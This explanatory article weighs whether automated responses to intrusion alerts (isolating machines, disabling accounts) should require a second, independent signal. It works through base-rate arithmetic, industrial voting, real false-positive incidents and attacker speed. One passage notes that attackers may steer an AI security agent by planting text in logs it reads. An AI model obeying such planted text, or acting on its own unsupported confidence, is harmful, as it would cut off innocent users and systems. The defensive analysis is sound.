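# Requiring independent signals before automated responses to intrusion alerts

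## Alerts, automated responses and why most alerts are false

Intrusion detection means monitoring computers, accounts and network traffic for signs that someone has broken in or is misusing their access. The monitoring software, called a sensor, raises an alert when activity matches a pattern of attack or differs enough from normal. For a long time, a person then decided how to respond. Many security products can now respond within seconds by isolating a computer from the network, disabling an account or blocking traffic. A fast enough response can stop data theft or the spread of ransomware, malicious software that encrypts an organisation's files for extortion. But most alerts are false, and an automatic response to a false alert takes a working computer or account away from someone who was only doing their job. The proposal is therefore for software to hold back its more drastic responses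 until a second, independent signal supports the first.

### One alert, from log record to response

Suppose an employee runs certutil, a Windows utility for handling digital certificates, with the option that rewrites a file as plain text characters (Base64 encoding). Windows can log every program that starts, along with the exact command and the user who ran it, and a detection rule is a standing query over such records. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026), a study of how a large public collection of rules changed over nine years, reproduces a rule that detects this use of certutil. It matches a record if the program is certutil, identified by either its filename or the original name inside the file, and the command includes the encoding option. Attackers encode files this way to disguise data they are sending out of a network. Administrators also do it for routine reasons,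 and the rule includes a note that legitimate use will trigger it.

The rule applies to each record separately, so anything else the same user did that morning doesn't affect whether the alert goes off.

In a large organisation, the record usually goes to a SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects logs and alerts from many sensors and runs rules over them. A match puts an alert in the queue of the security operations centre (SOC), the team that reviews alerts and responds to incidents. An analyst then triages the alert, making a first decision to dismiss or escalate it. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which "Tier 1" analysts do the triage and a second tier investigates what they escalate. Here the analyst would want to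 know whether the employee's job involves certificates and whether a large upload followed. Neither fact is in the log record, so the rule alone cannot show whether the activity is an attack. If it is not, the alert is a false positive. If it is, somebody has to respond, perhaps through EDR (endpoint detection and response) software, a sensor on the computer that can also act on it.

The certutil rule is a signature, meaning it describes a known trick. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, published in 2007 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contrasts signatures with anomaly detection, which compares activity with a profile of normal behaviour built up over days or weeks. Anomaly detection can find attacks that nobody has described before, but it can also flag harmless activity that is missing from the profile. If a department moves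 large files once a month, and the move did not fall within the training period, the next one will probably raise an alert. According to NIST, no product can eliminate all false positives and missed attacks, and reducing one usually increases the other. Many organisations accept more false positives to miss fewer attacks.

Maintainers reduce false alerts where they can. One rule that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined raises an alert when someone deletes or disables important scheduled tasks, including those of Microsoft's Defender antivirus. Every Defender upgrade removed and restored these tasks, so each upgrade raised an alert until a maintainer excluded events caused by machine accounts rather than people. The exclusion applied only to that rule.

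One reason to assess a sensor's rules separately is that some may be much more reliable than others. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) studied a company network where Falco, an open-source sensor used mainly on Linux systems, raised 15,060 alerts in one week, all from six rules. A single reliability rating for Falco on that network would average over all six rules and hide any differences between them.

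### What a response breaks when the alert is false

The common automated responses differ a good deal in how much they interrupt.

| Response | What it does | What it breaks if the alert was false |
|---|---|---|
| Kill a process | Ends one running program | Work in that program: an unsaved document, or a backup halfway through |
| Block a domain | Stops the organisation's computers from reaching one internet name | Every service under that name, for every employee: a payroll supplier, say, or a source of software updates |
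| Isolate a computer | Cuts most of its network traffic | One person's working day if it is a laptop; the work of everyone who depends on it if it is a server |
| Disable an account | Stops the account from signing in | A person's access to email and files; if programs use the account to log in to one another, those programs too |
| Shut down a server | Stops the machine and everything on it | Every service the server runs, until staff restart it and check its data |

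Most of these are forms of containment, a response that cuts off a suspected attacker. How much harm a response does depends heavily on the machine it affects. The same command can inconvenience one clerk on one machine and stop a hospital ward from reading its patients' records on another. A high-risk response is one that would cause serious harm if the alert were false, such as isolating a hospital's records server.

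Vendors have tried to make automated responses less disruptive. The automatic attack disruption feature in Microsoft Defender offers "contain user" as a narrower alternative to "disable user". Containing a user leaves the account enabled but blocks its use on devices that Defender protects, while letting normal business traffic through where possible. When Defender isolates a computer, the isolation has a time limit, and the machine stays connected to the security services that investigators need. Microsoft also says that a security team can undo every automatic action. This is a good safeguard for a laptop but a weaker one for the records server, because staff would already have spent an hour unable to read charts by the time the server was reconnected.

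The response options in NIST's guide include ending the suspicious session, blocking the offending account or address, and blocking all access to the target. Blocking all access denies the service to its legitimate users, as an attacker might, whether or not there was an attack. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other partners, also warns of disruption when a badly configured platform mistakes ordinary behaviour for an incident and isolates the system concerned.

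### The base-rate argument

How often that mistake happens depends on the sensor's precision, the share of its alerts that are true. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson showed why even an accurate sensor usually does not have high precision.

He began with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, both for people who have a disease and for people who do not. One person in 10,000 has the disease. In a population of a million, 100 people have it, and 99 of them test positive. Of the 999,900 healthy people, 1% also test positive, which makes 9,999. So of the 10,098 people who test positive, only 99, or about 1%, are ill. Most people guess a far higher percentage because they focus on the accuracy of the test and forget how rare the disease is. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy, and the base rate is the share of the whole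 population that has the condition.

In intrusion detection, the base rate is the share of all activity that is an attack. Suppose an organisation has 100,000 sessions a day, a session being one stretch of a user's activity on a system, and 10 of them are malicious. Sensor A detects 90% of attacks and falsely flags 1% of benign sessions, so it raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones a day. Its precision, the share of its alerts that are true, is about 0.9%.

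With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate (the share of attacks that raise an alert) and *f* for the false-alarm rate (the share of benign activity that does), the general formula is

precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

When attacks are rare, 1 − *b* is almost 1 and the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. The effect is clear when sensor A stays the same and only the number of attacks changes.

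| Malicious sessions per 100,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 90.9% |

The sensor is no better in the last row than in the first. A better detection rate would hardly help. If sensor A caught all 10 attacks in the original case, its precision would rise only to 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate does help, but the cut has to be enormous. For half of its alerts to be true, sensor A could raise only 9 false alarms a day instead of 1,000, a false-alarm rate of roughly 1 in 11,000.

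Axelsson's own example was a small installation with a few tens of workstations that logged a million records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each touching ten records on average, so 2 records in 100,000 were part of an attack. Even a sensor that missed nothing would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 to reach a precision of 66%. If it caught only 70% of attacks, precision would fall only slightly, to about 58%. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, precision would fall to around 2%, and he thought nobody would then care when the alarm went off. When he compared these requirements with published tests of the detectors of the day, a few of the best came close, but several had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high.

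This argument rests on assumed probabilities, which Axelsson acknowledged were subjective and needed measurement. The result also depends on whether one counts log records or sessions, since a day contains many more records, but attacks are uncommon by any plausible unit. Axelsson expected faster computers to produce more benign records without a matching rise in intrusions. A quarter of a century later, Ndichu and colleagues still treat the low base rate as a primary cause of analysts' overload.

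People who argue about automated response often miss the distinction between precision, the share of alerts that are true, and the false-alarm rate, the share of benign sessions that trigger an alert. Sensor A has a false-alarm rate of 1%, yet 99% of its alerts are false. People in the field use the term "false-positive rate" loosely enough to hide this difference. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran note that security analysts speak of false-positive rates near 99%. These must be shares of alerts, since a sensor that flagged 99% of all benign activity would be useless. A vendor who advertises a false-positive rate of 1% may mean that 1% of the product's alerts are false, which would be superb, or that it flags 1% of benign sessions, as sensor A does.

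The other distinction is between the sensor and its rules. Imagine that one of sensor A's rules raised 5 alerts that day, 4 of them true, and that its remaining rules raised 1,004 alerts, 5 of them true. The totals are the same as before, but the first rule's precision is 80% and that of the others together is 0.5%. A policy of always acting on sensor A alone would have triggered responses to 1,000 false alerts that day, while a policy of never doing so would ignore a rule that may deserve some trust.

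Automatically disabling an account on every alert would be a disaster because it would lock out users about a thousand times a day to stop nine attacks. An analyst who reviewed the same thousand false alerts would only waste a great deal of time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the system pointless. An alert from sensor A still justifies a closer look, though hardly a shutdown, because it raises the chance that a given session is malicious some ninetyfold, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 112.

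### From intrusion prevention to AI agents

Automated response predates the current interest in it. In NIST's guide, the difference between an intrusion prevention system and an intrusion detection system is that the former can also try to stop an attack. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (Radack, 2007) explains that administrators could usually switch prevention on or off for each type of alert and choose the form it took. They could therefore allow automated responses for a trusted rule and only alerts for a noisy one, which is a crude way of matching responses to evidence.

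A security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform runs playbooks, which are predefined sequences of steps for given kinds of event. Because the platform connects to firewalls, EDR software and other tools, an alert from one sensor can lead to action by several other tools. The Australian Signals Directorate lists quarantining a system, blocking traffic and revoking credentials among the possible steps. It also considers these platforms unsuitable for most organisations that lack an established SIEM or an experienced security team.

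Customers decide what triggers a response in a playbook, whereas Microsoft decides what triggers its attack disruption. Attack disruption combines signals from devices, accounts, email and applications into one incident, and acts only where its detectors reach a precision of 99% or more on real production data. Microsoft reports this figure itself, based on its own classification of incidents. Precision is the right measure because it is the share of alerts that are correct, and the figure is compatible with the base-rate argument because Microsoft lets only selected detectors trigger a response.

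The latest step in automating responses is the AI agent, a system, usually built on a language model, that queries security tools about an alert and may also carry out the response. Blackpoint Cyber, a security company, released one in July 2026 that autonomously contains high-confidence threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026). An agent can gather the kind of context that the analyst wanted in the certutil case, but it may not do so before it acts.

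Attackers have automated too. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert issued on 30 November, describes numerous incidents in the United States in which intruders used tools driven by language models. The intruders used familiar techniques, but worked faster and attacked more targets. The next day, the FBI launched an advice programme called Countershift, as Zurier reported in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (2026). The programme's first guide, *Countershift 01*, urges organisations to decide in advance which containment actions can run automatically "when predefined conditions are met".

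One possible condition for an automated high-risk response is corroboration by an independent signal, meaning that a further signal about the same machine, account or event supports the alert. Uetz and colleagues give the example of a crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outbound traffic. Each may mean nothing on its own, but together on one system within a day they suggest an infection and data theft. Signals are independent when a false alarm in one does not make a false alarm in the other more likely. Two alerts derived from the same certutil log record would not be independent, because they share a common cause, which is a single fault, data source or attacker action that can make several signals wrong together. People who favour requiring corroboration argue that two independent sensors will seldom raise a false alarm about the same session, so precision rises steeply when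 a response requires alerts from both.

Their opponents would let software act on one strong signal. They point out that some rules are very rarely wrong, and that an attacker can use the time a defender spends waiting for confirmation, or may never trigger a second sensor. A third group rejects any fixed number of signals and would require stronger evidence for more disruptive actions. Killing a process on a laptop might need only a fairly good alert, while shutting down the hospital's server would need much stronger evidence.

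## The case for requiring a second, independent signal

Supporters of a corroboration rule doubt that tuning sensor A will ever reduce its thousand false alerts a day enough, so they would rather combine it with a second ordinary sensor.

### How a second signal changes the odds

The gain is easiest to work out in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. With 10 malicious sessions among 100,000, the odds that a given session is malicious are 10 to 99,990, or 1 to 9,999. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then takes a simple form:

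odds after an alert = odds before it × (*d* / *f*).

Here *d* is again the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The likelihood ratio, *d*/*f*, is how many times more likely a malicious session is to raise an alert than a benign one. For sensor A it is 90% divided by 1%, or 90. One alert therefore raises the odds that a session is malicious from 1:9,999 to 90:9,999, or about 1:111, which is the same 0.9% precision as before.

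If a second sensor, B, has the same error rates as sensor A and its errors are independent of A's, an alert from B on the same session multiplies the odds by 90 again. The odds become 8,100 to 9,999, a precision of about 45%. An alert from a third such sensor, C, would raise them to 729,000 to 9,999, or about 73 to 1.

| Sensors that must all raise an alert | Attacks caught per day | Benign sessions hit per day | Precision | Detection rate |
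|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 90% |
| A and B | 8.1 | 10 | 45% | 81% |
| A, B and C | 7.3 | 0.1 | 99% | 73% |

Requiring two sensors to agree instead of relying on one prevents automatic responses to 990 legitimate sessions a day, but also to 0.9 attacks a day. That is 1,100 wrongful responses avoided for every attack that no longer triggers an automatic response. To get the same result from sensor A alone, its makers would have to cut its false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to 1 in 10,000, while losing almost no detection. Axelsson's comparison with the detectors of his day suggests that this would be hard.

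A second signal also helps a rule that is already good. A rule with 80% precision starts from odds of 4 to 1, and confirmation by sensor B would raise them to 360 to 1. Wrong responses would fall from one in five to one in 361.

However, much depends on the quality of the second signal. A sign-in at an odd hour, for example, might be only ten times as common in malicious sessions as in benign ones. Adding it to an alert from sensor A brings the precision to about 8%, which hardly justifies disabling an account. A rule that only counts signals would treat this pair the same as alerts from sensors A and B. The multiplication also assumes that the sensors' errors are unrelated. If whatever caused a false alert from sensor A also causes one from sensor B, the second alert adds little.

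### Voting in industrial safety systems

Process plants have a similar problem. A safety instrumented system might monitor the pressure in a vessel and shut the plant down if the pressure rises too high. A faulty sensor can trigger a shutdown when there is no danger, which engineers call a spurious trip, or fail to trigger one when there is. Designers therefore use several sensors and combine their signals by vote. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018) compares the common arrangements using one set of illustrative failure rates.

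| Sensors that must agree | Chance of failing to act in real danger | Spurious trips compared with one sensor |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 3.3% | Same |
| Either of two | 0.14% | Twice as many |
| Both of two | 6.6% | About 1,550 times fewer |
| Any two of three | 0.43% | About 520 times fewer |

Requiring both of two sensors is the industrial counterpart of requiring both A and B, and it likewise doubles the chance of missing a real danger. Requiring any two of three sensors leads to fewer missed dangers and fewer false shutdowns than relying on a single sensor. It is also the most expensive and complicated of the four arrangements. Kenexis says it is popular where a plant needs a high level of safety but cannot tolerate frequent false shutdowns.

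The same vote works for sensors A, B and C. At least two of them would flag 9.7 of the 10 daily attacks and about 30 benign sessions. Precision is about 25%, lower than when A and B must both fire, but the vote catches more attacks than sensor A alone and flags 97% fewer benign sessions. Requiring corroboration therefore need not reduce detection if the organisation can run a third sensor.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* describes a reactor protection system with four sensors split between two channels. The system shuts down the reactor only if at least one sensor in each channel trips, so two sensors in the same channel are not enough. A security team could copy this by requiring one alert from the computer and one from the sign-in system before an automated response. Five alerts from the same endpoint product would then not be enough to trigger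 it.

Engineers take false shutdowns seriously even though a shutdown normally leaves the plant in a safe state. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, list lost production, stress on equipment, dangers during the restart and a loss of confidence in the shutdown system. They add that IEC 61511, a standard for such systems, requires designers to estimate the rate of false shutdowns and take it into account. A hospital's records server has no such safe state, because cutting it off is itself harmful. On this point, the argument for guarding against false shutdowns is stronger in security than in industrial plants.

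The comparison fails more seriously because nobody is trying to defeat a pressure gauge. When one gauge sticks or its wire breaks, the other two usually keep working. An intruder who knows that a response requires two alerts can look for a method that only one sensor detects, or try to disable a sensor. The 97% detection rate for two of three sensors assumes that misses happen by chance, which is often untrue against a competent attacker.

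Software weakens the comparison even without an attacker. According to a report for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, designers of analogue protection systems could usually attribute simultaneous failures to slow processes such as corrosion, but this was no longer true once the systems contained software. The large reductions in the table apply to sensors that fail independently. If 2% of spurious trips affected all the sensors at once, the reduction would be at most fiftyfold.

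### When software acted on one faulty detection

On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee released update 5958 to the file of malware descriptions that its product uses. *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), a notice from US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, explains that the product then mistook svchost.exe, a valid Windows system file, for malicious code on computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3. The damage began when the product tried to clean the file, which made the computers restart over and over. They could not receive a correction over the network in that state, so technicians had to visit each one.

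About a third of Rhode Island's hospitals stopped treating emergency-room patients without traumatic injuries and postponed some elective operations, according to CBS News' *Anti-Virus Program Causes PC Reboot Mayhem*. Kentucky state police were ordered to shut down the computers in their patrol cars. McAfee said 0.5% of its corporate customers were affected, according to Prince (2010) in *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach*.

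The second case did less damage but comes closer to an experiment, because the same faulty logic could run with or without an automated response. On 13 January 2023 Microsoft distributed faulty detection logic for a Defender rule that stops macros in Office documents from calling Windows functions. The rule matched harmless files, mostly shortcuts for opening programs. In block mode Defender deleted these files, while in audit mode it only recorded what it would have done. Woodgate (2023) states in *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* that customers without the rule in block mode suffered no impact. The corrected update stopped the deletions but did not bring the shortcuts back, and ten days later Microsoft was still improving the script that restored them.

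A case from February 2026 fits the argument best because the response was containment. SentinelOne, which sells EDR software, uses reputation feeds, which are lists that rate files as good or bad. One feed from another company wrongly rated a single benign file as bad. SentinelOne's *Elevated False Positive Alert Activity* (2026) reports that this error led to alerts across several regions of the world and, for some customers who had switched on automatic enforcement, to working computers being quarantined from the network.

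In all three cases, a second signal would probably have helped if it had come from a different kind of evidence. A harmless file gives a sensor that monitors network traffic or sign-ins nothing in particular to detect. More alerts of the same kind would have made things worse. A naive correlation rule could easily have mistaken thousands of identical detections for an outbreak, and people made that mistake too. Peter Juvinall, a systems administrator at Illinois State University, told CBS News that he at first thought a virus had caused the McAfee restarts.

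These are notorious failures, and nobody has a matching list of the attacks that a single detection stopped on the same days, so they cannot show how often acting on one signal goes wrong. They do show that false alarms can arrive all at once. The calculation for sensor A spreads them evenly, at a thousand a day, but a bad update can produce years' worth in a morning and affect every ward of a hospital at the same time. A rule could have excellent average precision before such an update.

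The danger is probably greatest just after a new threat appears, when vendors are in a hurry. McAfee had written its update to catch a current attack. In April 2026 Microsoft rushed out a detection after an incident involving stolen code-signing certificates from DigiCert, a company whose certificates computers use to decide which software and websites to trust. The detection was too broad and flagged DigiCert's legitimate root certificates as malware. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*, reports that administrators found the certificates gone from some Windows systems, and that some organisations rebuilt machines that had nothing wrong with them. Hanspal (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware*, expected an update to restore the missing certificates automatically, but these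 organisations had already lost time to rebuilding.

### Forged alerts

An attacker may also trigger a false alarm deliberately. If a single alert is enough to disable an account or isolate a server, anyone who can produce that alert at will can use the defender's own software to cause an outage. They may not need to break in, because imitating the signs of an attack on the target account or machine could be enough.

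High precision does not protect against someone who triggers an alert deliberately. Sensor A's likelihood ratio of 90 depends on benign sessions setting it off only 1% of the time, and that rate applies to people going about their work. Someone who imitates an attack can set it off every time. A rule with no history of false alarms may even be the best one to trigger deliberately, because the organisation is more likely to let it start a response on its own.

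Requiring a second signal makes it harder for an attacker to trigger an automated response with a forged alert. The attacker must forge two signals about the same target at about the same time, and if one comes from the computer and the other from the sign-in system, the attacker probably has to deceive two separate products. How much harder this is depends on whether one action can set off both signals. A burst of strange sign-ins might do so if both sensors read the same sign-in log.

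Attackers may also be able to steer an AI agent by planting text in a log that it reads. In *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, an opinion piece in the Russian trade press, Antipov (2026) would let agents investigate on their own within set limits but would put tighter limits on their power to block systems and accounts, because a model's confidence is no substitute for evidence. Under a rule requiring a second, independent signal, an agent's certainty about an alert would likewise not count as the second signal, because the agent formed it by reading the first.

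### Microsoft's attack disruption

Microsoft's automatic attack disruption is the largest working example of something like this policy. The software correlates signals from different sources into one incident, identifies the machines and accounts the attacker controls, and then contains or disables them. Microsoft contrasts this with older methods that block on a single indicator of compromise.

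Before a new detector can trigger these automated responses, Microsoft runs it in audit mode, as customers could have done with the shortcut rule, and then releases it gradually. Specialists continue to review the actions after release. Customers can exempt particular accounts, devices and addresses, but Microsoft advises against it because the software will not protect an exempt server.

In the organisation with 10 malicious sessions among 100,000, reaching the 99% precision that Microsoft requires for containment would take a combined likelihood ratio of about 990,000. Three independent sensors as good as sensor A would fall slightly short of that. A single sensor would need an extremely low false-alarm rate to reach it, so it makes sense that Microsoft built the system on correlation.

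Microsoft's method for calculating its own precision figure leaves room for doubt. To decide whether a detection was right, the company combines machine-learning output, correlation across its products and expert judgement. Some of the evidence used to grade the detectors is therefore of the same kind as the evidence that triggers them. If the same mistake affected both, the software could contain an innocent user and Microsoft could count it as a success. The experts should catch some of these errors, and customers would presumably complain about others.

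Attack disruption also does not strictly require independent signals. It began in November 2022 by correlating signals from several products, but in October 2023 Microsoft extended it to customers who had only its endpoint product, and said it could stop a campaign after detecting the start of an attack on a single device. Several signals from one endpoint sensor can still add up to good evidence, but they share a source. Microsoft requires a certain level of precision, however the detector reaches it, so supporters of a strict two-signal rule cannot cite the product as a straightforward precedent.

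Supporters of a second signal can fairly cite Microsoft's attack disruption software as evidence that corroboration can be fast. Microsoft says that in August 2023, intruders at a medical research laboratory connected to a database server and began to collect passwords, the first step towards reaching 55 other devices. The software shut them out of every device in the laboratory before an analyst acted. By the company's internal count, attack disruption had saved 91% of targeted devices from attempts to encrypt them. These figures come from a vendor's product announcement, but software can clearly look for further evidence without waiting for a person.

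### Attacks that only one sensor can see

One objection to a two-signal rule is that some attacks will set off only sensor A. The software would then not isolate the machine, and the attack would continue.

Supporters can reply, first, that an unconfirmed alert is much weaker evidence of an attack than it looks. Of the 1,009 sessions that sensor A flags in a day, sensor B also flags 8.1 attacks and 10 benign sessions. That leaves 0.9 of an attack among about 990 benign sessions, or about 1 in 1,100. The odds of an attack are therefore ten times lower when sensor B does not confirm the alert. If the organisation responded automatically to these alerts as well, it would catch the remaining attacks but bring back almost all the wrongful responses that it adopted the rule to avoid.

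This reply works only if sensor B had a fair chance of detecting the attack. If B monitors network traffic and the laptop was offline, or if B's logs never arrived, the lack of an alert from B is not evidence either way, and the odds stay at 1 to 111. Antipov warns that AI investigators can make this mistake. Without the network log, an agent cannot determine whether a suspicious program contacted an outside server, and it should not treat the missing record as a sign of safety. A sensible corroboration rule would therefore have to distinguish between a sensor that was able to detect the attack but recorded nothing and one that was unable to detect it.

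Requiring a second signal can cause the automatic response to miss many attacks if one sensor has blind spots. Suppose that 3 of the 10 daily attacks leave no trace that sensor B could detect. A and B together would then catch 5.7 attacks a day instead of 8.1, so the response would miss nearly half. Adding a third sensor, C, that can detect all ten attacks, and requiring signals from any two of the three, would raise the number caught to 9.2, slightly more than sensor A catches alone. If a second sensor adds nothing because it cannot detect the attacks that matter, the remedy is a better-placed sensor.

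Some attacks will remain that only sensor A can detect, and the rule prevents an automatic high-risk response to them. The software can still end the suspicious process, collect more evidence and put the case at the top of an analyst's queue, and the analyst can isolate the machine after reviewing the evidence. This takes time, and the organisation may not have enough if the intruder is already encrypting files.

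## The case for acting on one strong signal

Opponents of a two-signal requirement think the reliability of the evidence matters more than the number of signals. A single detection rule that is almost never wrong can be better evidence than two sensors that are often wrong. They also think that waiting for a second signal gives an intruder time to reach more machines. An intruder who controls one laptop at nine o'clock may control a file server by half past nine, and the organisation then has to cut off both.

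Security vendors tend to emphasize the argument about waiting. Adam Meyers, head of counter adversary operations at CrowdStrike, which sells EDR software, said when the company announced its annual threat report that security teams "must operate faster than the adversary to win" (CrowdStrike, 2026). Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, would take defensive AI "off the leash" so that it can find and remove threats at machine speed. Simple arithmetic supports the argument about accuracy, so that argument doesn't depend on vendors' claims.

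### One rare alarm against two common ones

The organisation in the earlier example has 10 malicious sessions among 100,000 a day, and its sensors A and B each flag 1% of benign sessions. Suppose it adds a narrow rule, R, that flags only one benign session in a million. Three sensors as good as A would all flag the same benign session equally rarely, if their errors were independent. R detects only half of all attacks, because it looks for one particular kind of behaviour.

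R's likelihood ratio is 50% divided by 0.0001%, or 500,000. One alert from R therefore raises the odds that a session is malicious from 1:9,999 to about 50:1, a precision of 98%.

| What triggers the response | Attacks caught per day | Benign sessions hit per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors A and B together | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |
| Rule R alone | 5.0 | 0.1 | 98% |
| Rule R, confirmed by sensor B | 4.5 | 0.001 | 99.98% |

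R misses more attacks than A and B do together, but its alerts are much more reliable. Even if it caught only one attack in 100, half of its alerts would be true, a slightly higher share than when A and B agree.

Requiring confirmation is a poor trade-off for R. Requiring B to confirm A's alerts spared 1,100 legitimate sessions for every attack it let through. For R, confirmation would prevent about one wrongful response every ten days and let through five attacks in the same period. An organisation can also combine the two policies and respond either when R raises an alert or when A and B agree. If the attacks missed by one policy are unrelated to those missed by the other, this would catch about 9 attacks a day and wrongly respond to about 10 benign sessions.

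The result depends on the base rate, as it did for sensor A, and ten malicious sessions a day is a lot. In an organisation with the same traffic but only one malicious session every 100 days, R would raise about 10 false alerts in that time and have an even chance of catching the one attack, so its precision would be about 5%. The pair A and B would do far worse, with 1,000 false alerts, but R's false-alarm rate of one in a million still doesn't justify every response in every organisation. Microsoft's 99% threshold for attack disruption avoids this problem because it sets precision directly. A faulty update, like the ones at McAfee and Microsoft, could also suddenly raise R's false-alarm rate.

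### Decoy credentials and mass encryption

Few rules are as good as R, but some signals come close because legitimate users have almost no reason to cause them.

To set up a decoy credential, an administrator creates an account with a tempting name, such as "backup-admin", and leaves its password in a file where an intruder would look for one. Employees have no reason to use the account, so an attempt to sign in with it is strong evidence that someone is trying out stolen passwords.

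An alert from a decoy account can still be a false alarm. A password-auditing tool may try every account on the network, a hired security tester may use any credentials they find, and a curious employee may find the file and try the password. The alert can also detect a real intrusion but identify the wrong computer. If the sign-in came through a shared remote-access gateway, the log may show only the gateway's address, and isolating the gateway would disconnect everyone who works from home. An intruder who recognises the decoy can also use it deliberately from a machine they want the defender to cut off.

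Mass file encryption is harder for an attacker to avoid, because ransomware has to rewrite files to do its damage. A detection rule can flag a program that opens hundreds of files within a minute and replaces their contents with data that looks random. Some backup and compression programs produce a similar pattern, and so does an encryption tool the company has just installed. A rule that didn't exempt these programs might stop a backup halfway through.

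This signal also appears only after the attacker has encrypted some files, and each second of delay lets the attacker encrypt more, so it best supports the case for letting software act at once.

But a growing share of extortion involves no encryption, so such a rule has nothing to find. Encryption appeared in 78% of the extortion cases in Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), after four years at around 90% or more. In the other cases the criminals relied on stolen data or direct pressure. Such a rule can also miss attacks on virtual machines, the simulated computers that many organisations run by the dozen on one physical server. Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026*, the annual review by Google's incident-response business Mandiant, that some ransomware groups now encrypt the storage underneath, which disables all the virtual machines at once and bypasses the security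 software inside them.

### How fast attackers move

The risk of waiting depends on how fast the intruder moves. The best-known timings come from companies that investigate break-ins, all of which sell products or services for stopping attackers. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) draws on its threat hunting and intelligence work. Unit 42, part of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, used more than 750 incidents from 2025, each serious enough that the victim's own team called for help. Mandiant sells investigations and advice. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases, 84% of them at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, and Sophos sells monitoring and response to such organisations.

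| What the clock measures, from first access | Time | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement to another machine | 29 minutes | Average for criminal intrusions | CrowdStrike |
| Movement to another machine | 27 seconds | Fastest single case | CrowdStrike |
| Data theft | 72 minutes | Upper limit of the fastest quarter | Unit 42 |
| Data theft | 2 days | Median | Unit 42 |
| Hand-off to a second criminal group | 22 seconds | Median, where there was a hand-off | Kutscher |
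| Attempt on Active Directory, which controls accounts on Windows networks | 3.4 hours | Median | Sophos |

CrowdStrike calls the time an intruder takes to reach another machine "breakout time". The average was 98 minutes in 2021 and 48 minutes in 2024. It has since fallen to 29 minutes, a 40% cut that the company describes as a 65% increase in speed. A few slow intrusions can pull the average well above the median, so the typical criminal may be faster still. The 27-second case is the fastest CrowdStrike has seen, and a policy designed around it would assume that every intruder is that fast.

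Unit 42's figure of 72 minutes is the time within which the fastest quarter of data thefts happened. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), the company's own summary, presents it as the time in the fastest cases, though some thefts happened sooner. The report also says that attacks are now four times faster, because the equivalent figure for 2024 was 285 minutes. Yet the share of incidents in which thieves took data within an hour rose only from 19% to 22%, so a modest shift among the fast cases produced a large change in the quartile. People also quote a time of 25 minutes, but that came from an attack that Unit 42 simulated with AI.

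Mandiant's 22-second figure is the median time between a break-in by criminals who specialise in gaining access and their hand-off of that access to another group, which may deploy ransomware. In 2022 the median was more than eight hours. It has fallen because the first group now often installs the second group's malicious software during the original infection. The measurement ends when the second group has access, which may be before it has stolen or encrypted anything. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that such hand-offs occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. Google Cloud (2026) nevertheless concludes from the 22-second figure that triage at human speed is obsolete.

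Kutscher argues, more practically, that security teams should treat routine malware alerts as urgent and deal with them before the second group starts work. This supports cleaning the infected computer quickly. But routine malware alerts are not rare, high-precision signals, so they are a poor basis for shutting down anything important.

Some intruders can steal data without reaching a second machine. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a group it calls Snarky Spider, which telephones employees, takes over their sign-in accounts and copies data from online applications. The group has stolen data less than five minutes after taking over an account. A rule that required movement between computers before responding would never trigger in such a case.

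CrowdStrike also gives a timeline for an attack on a US law firm in 2025. The caller persuaded an employee to grant remote access through Quick Assist, a Microsoft support tool. Less than three minutes later, the intruder ran a file-transfer program, which the firewall blocked, and then switched to Google Drive. The upload attempt began about four minutes after the first access and continued for more than an hour and twenty minutes. CrowdStrike's staff detected it before the theft was complete. A response after ten minutes could therefore still have protected many of the files.

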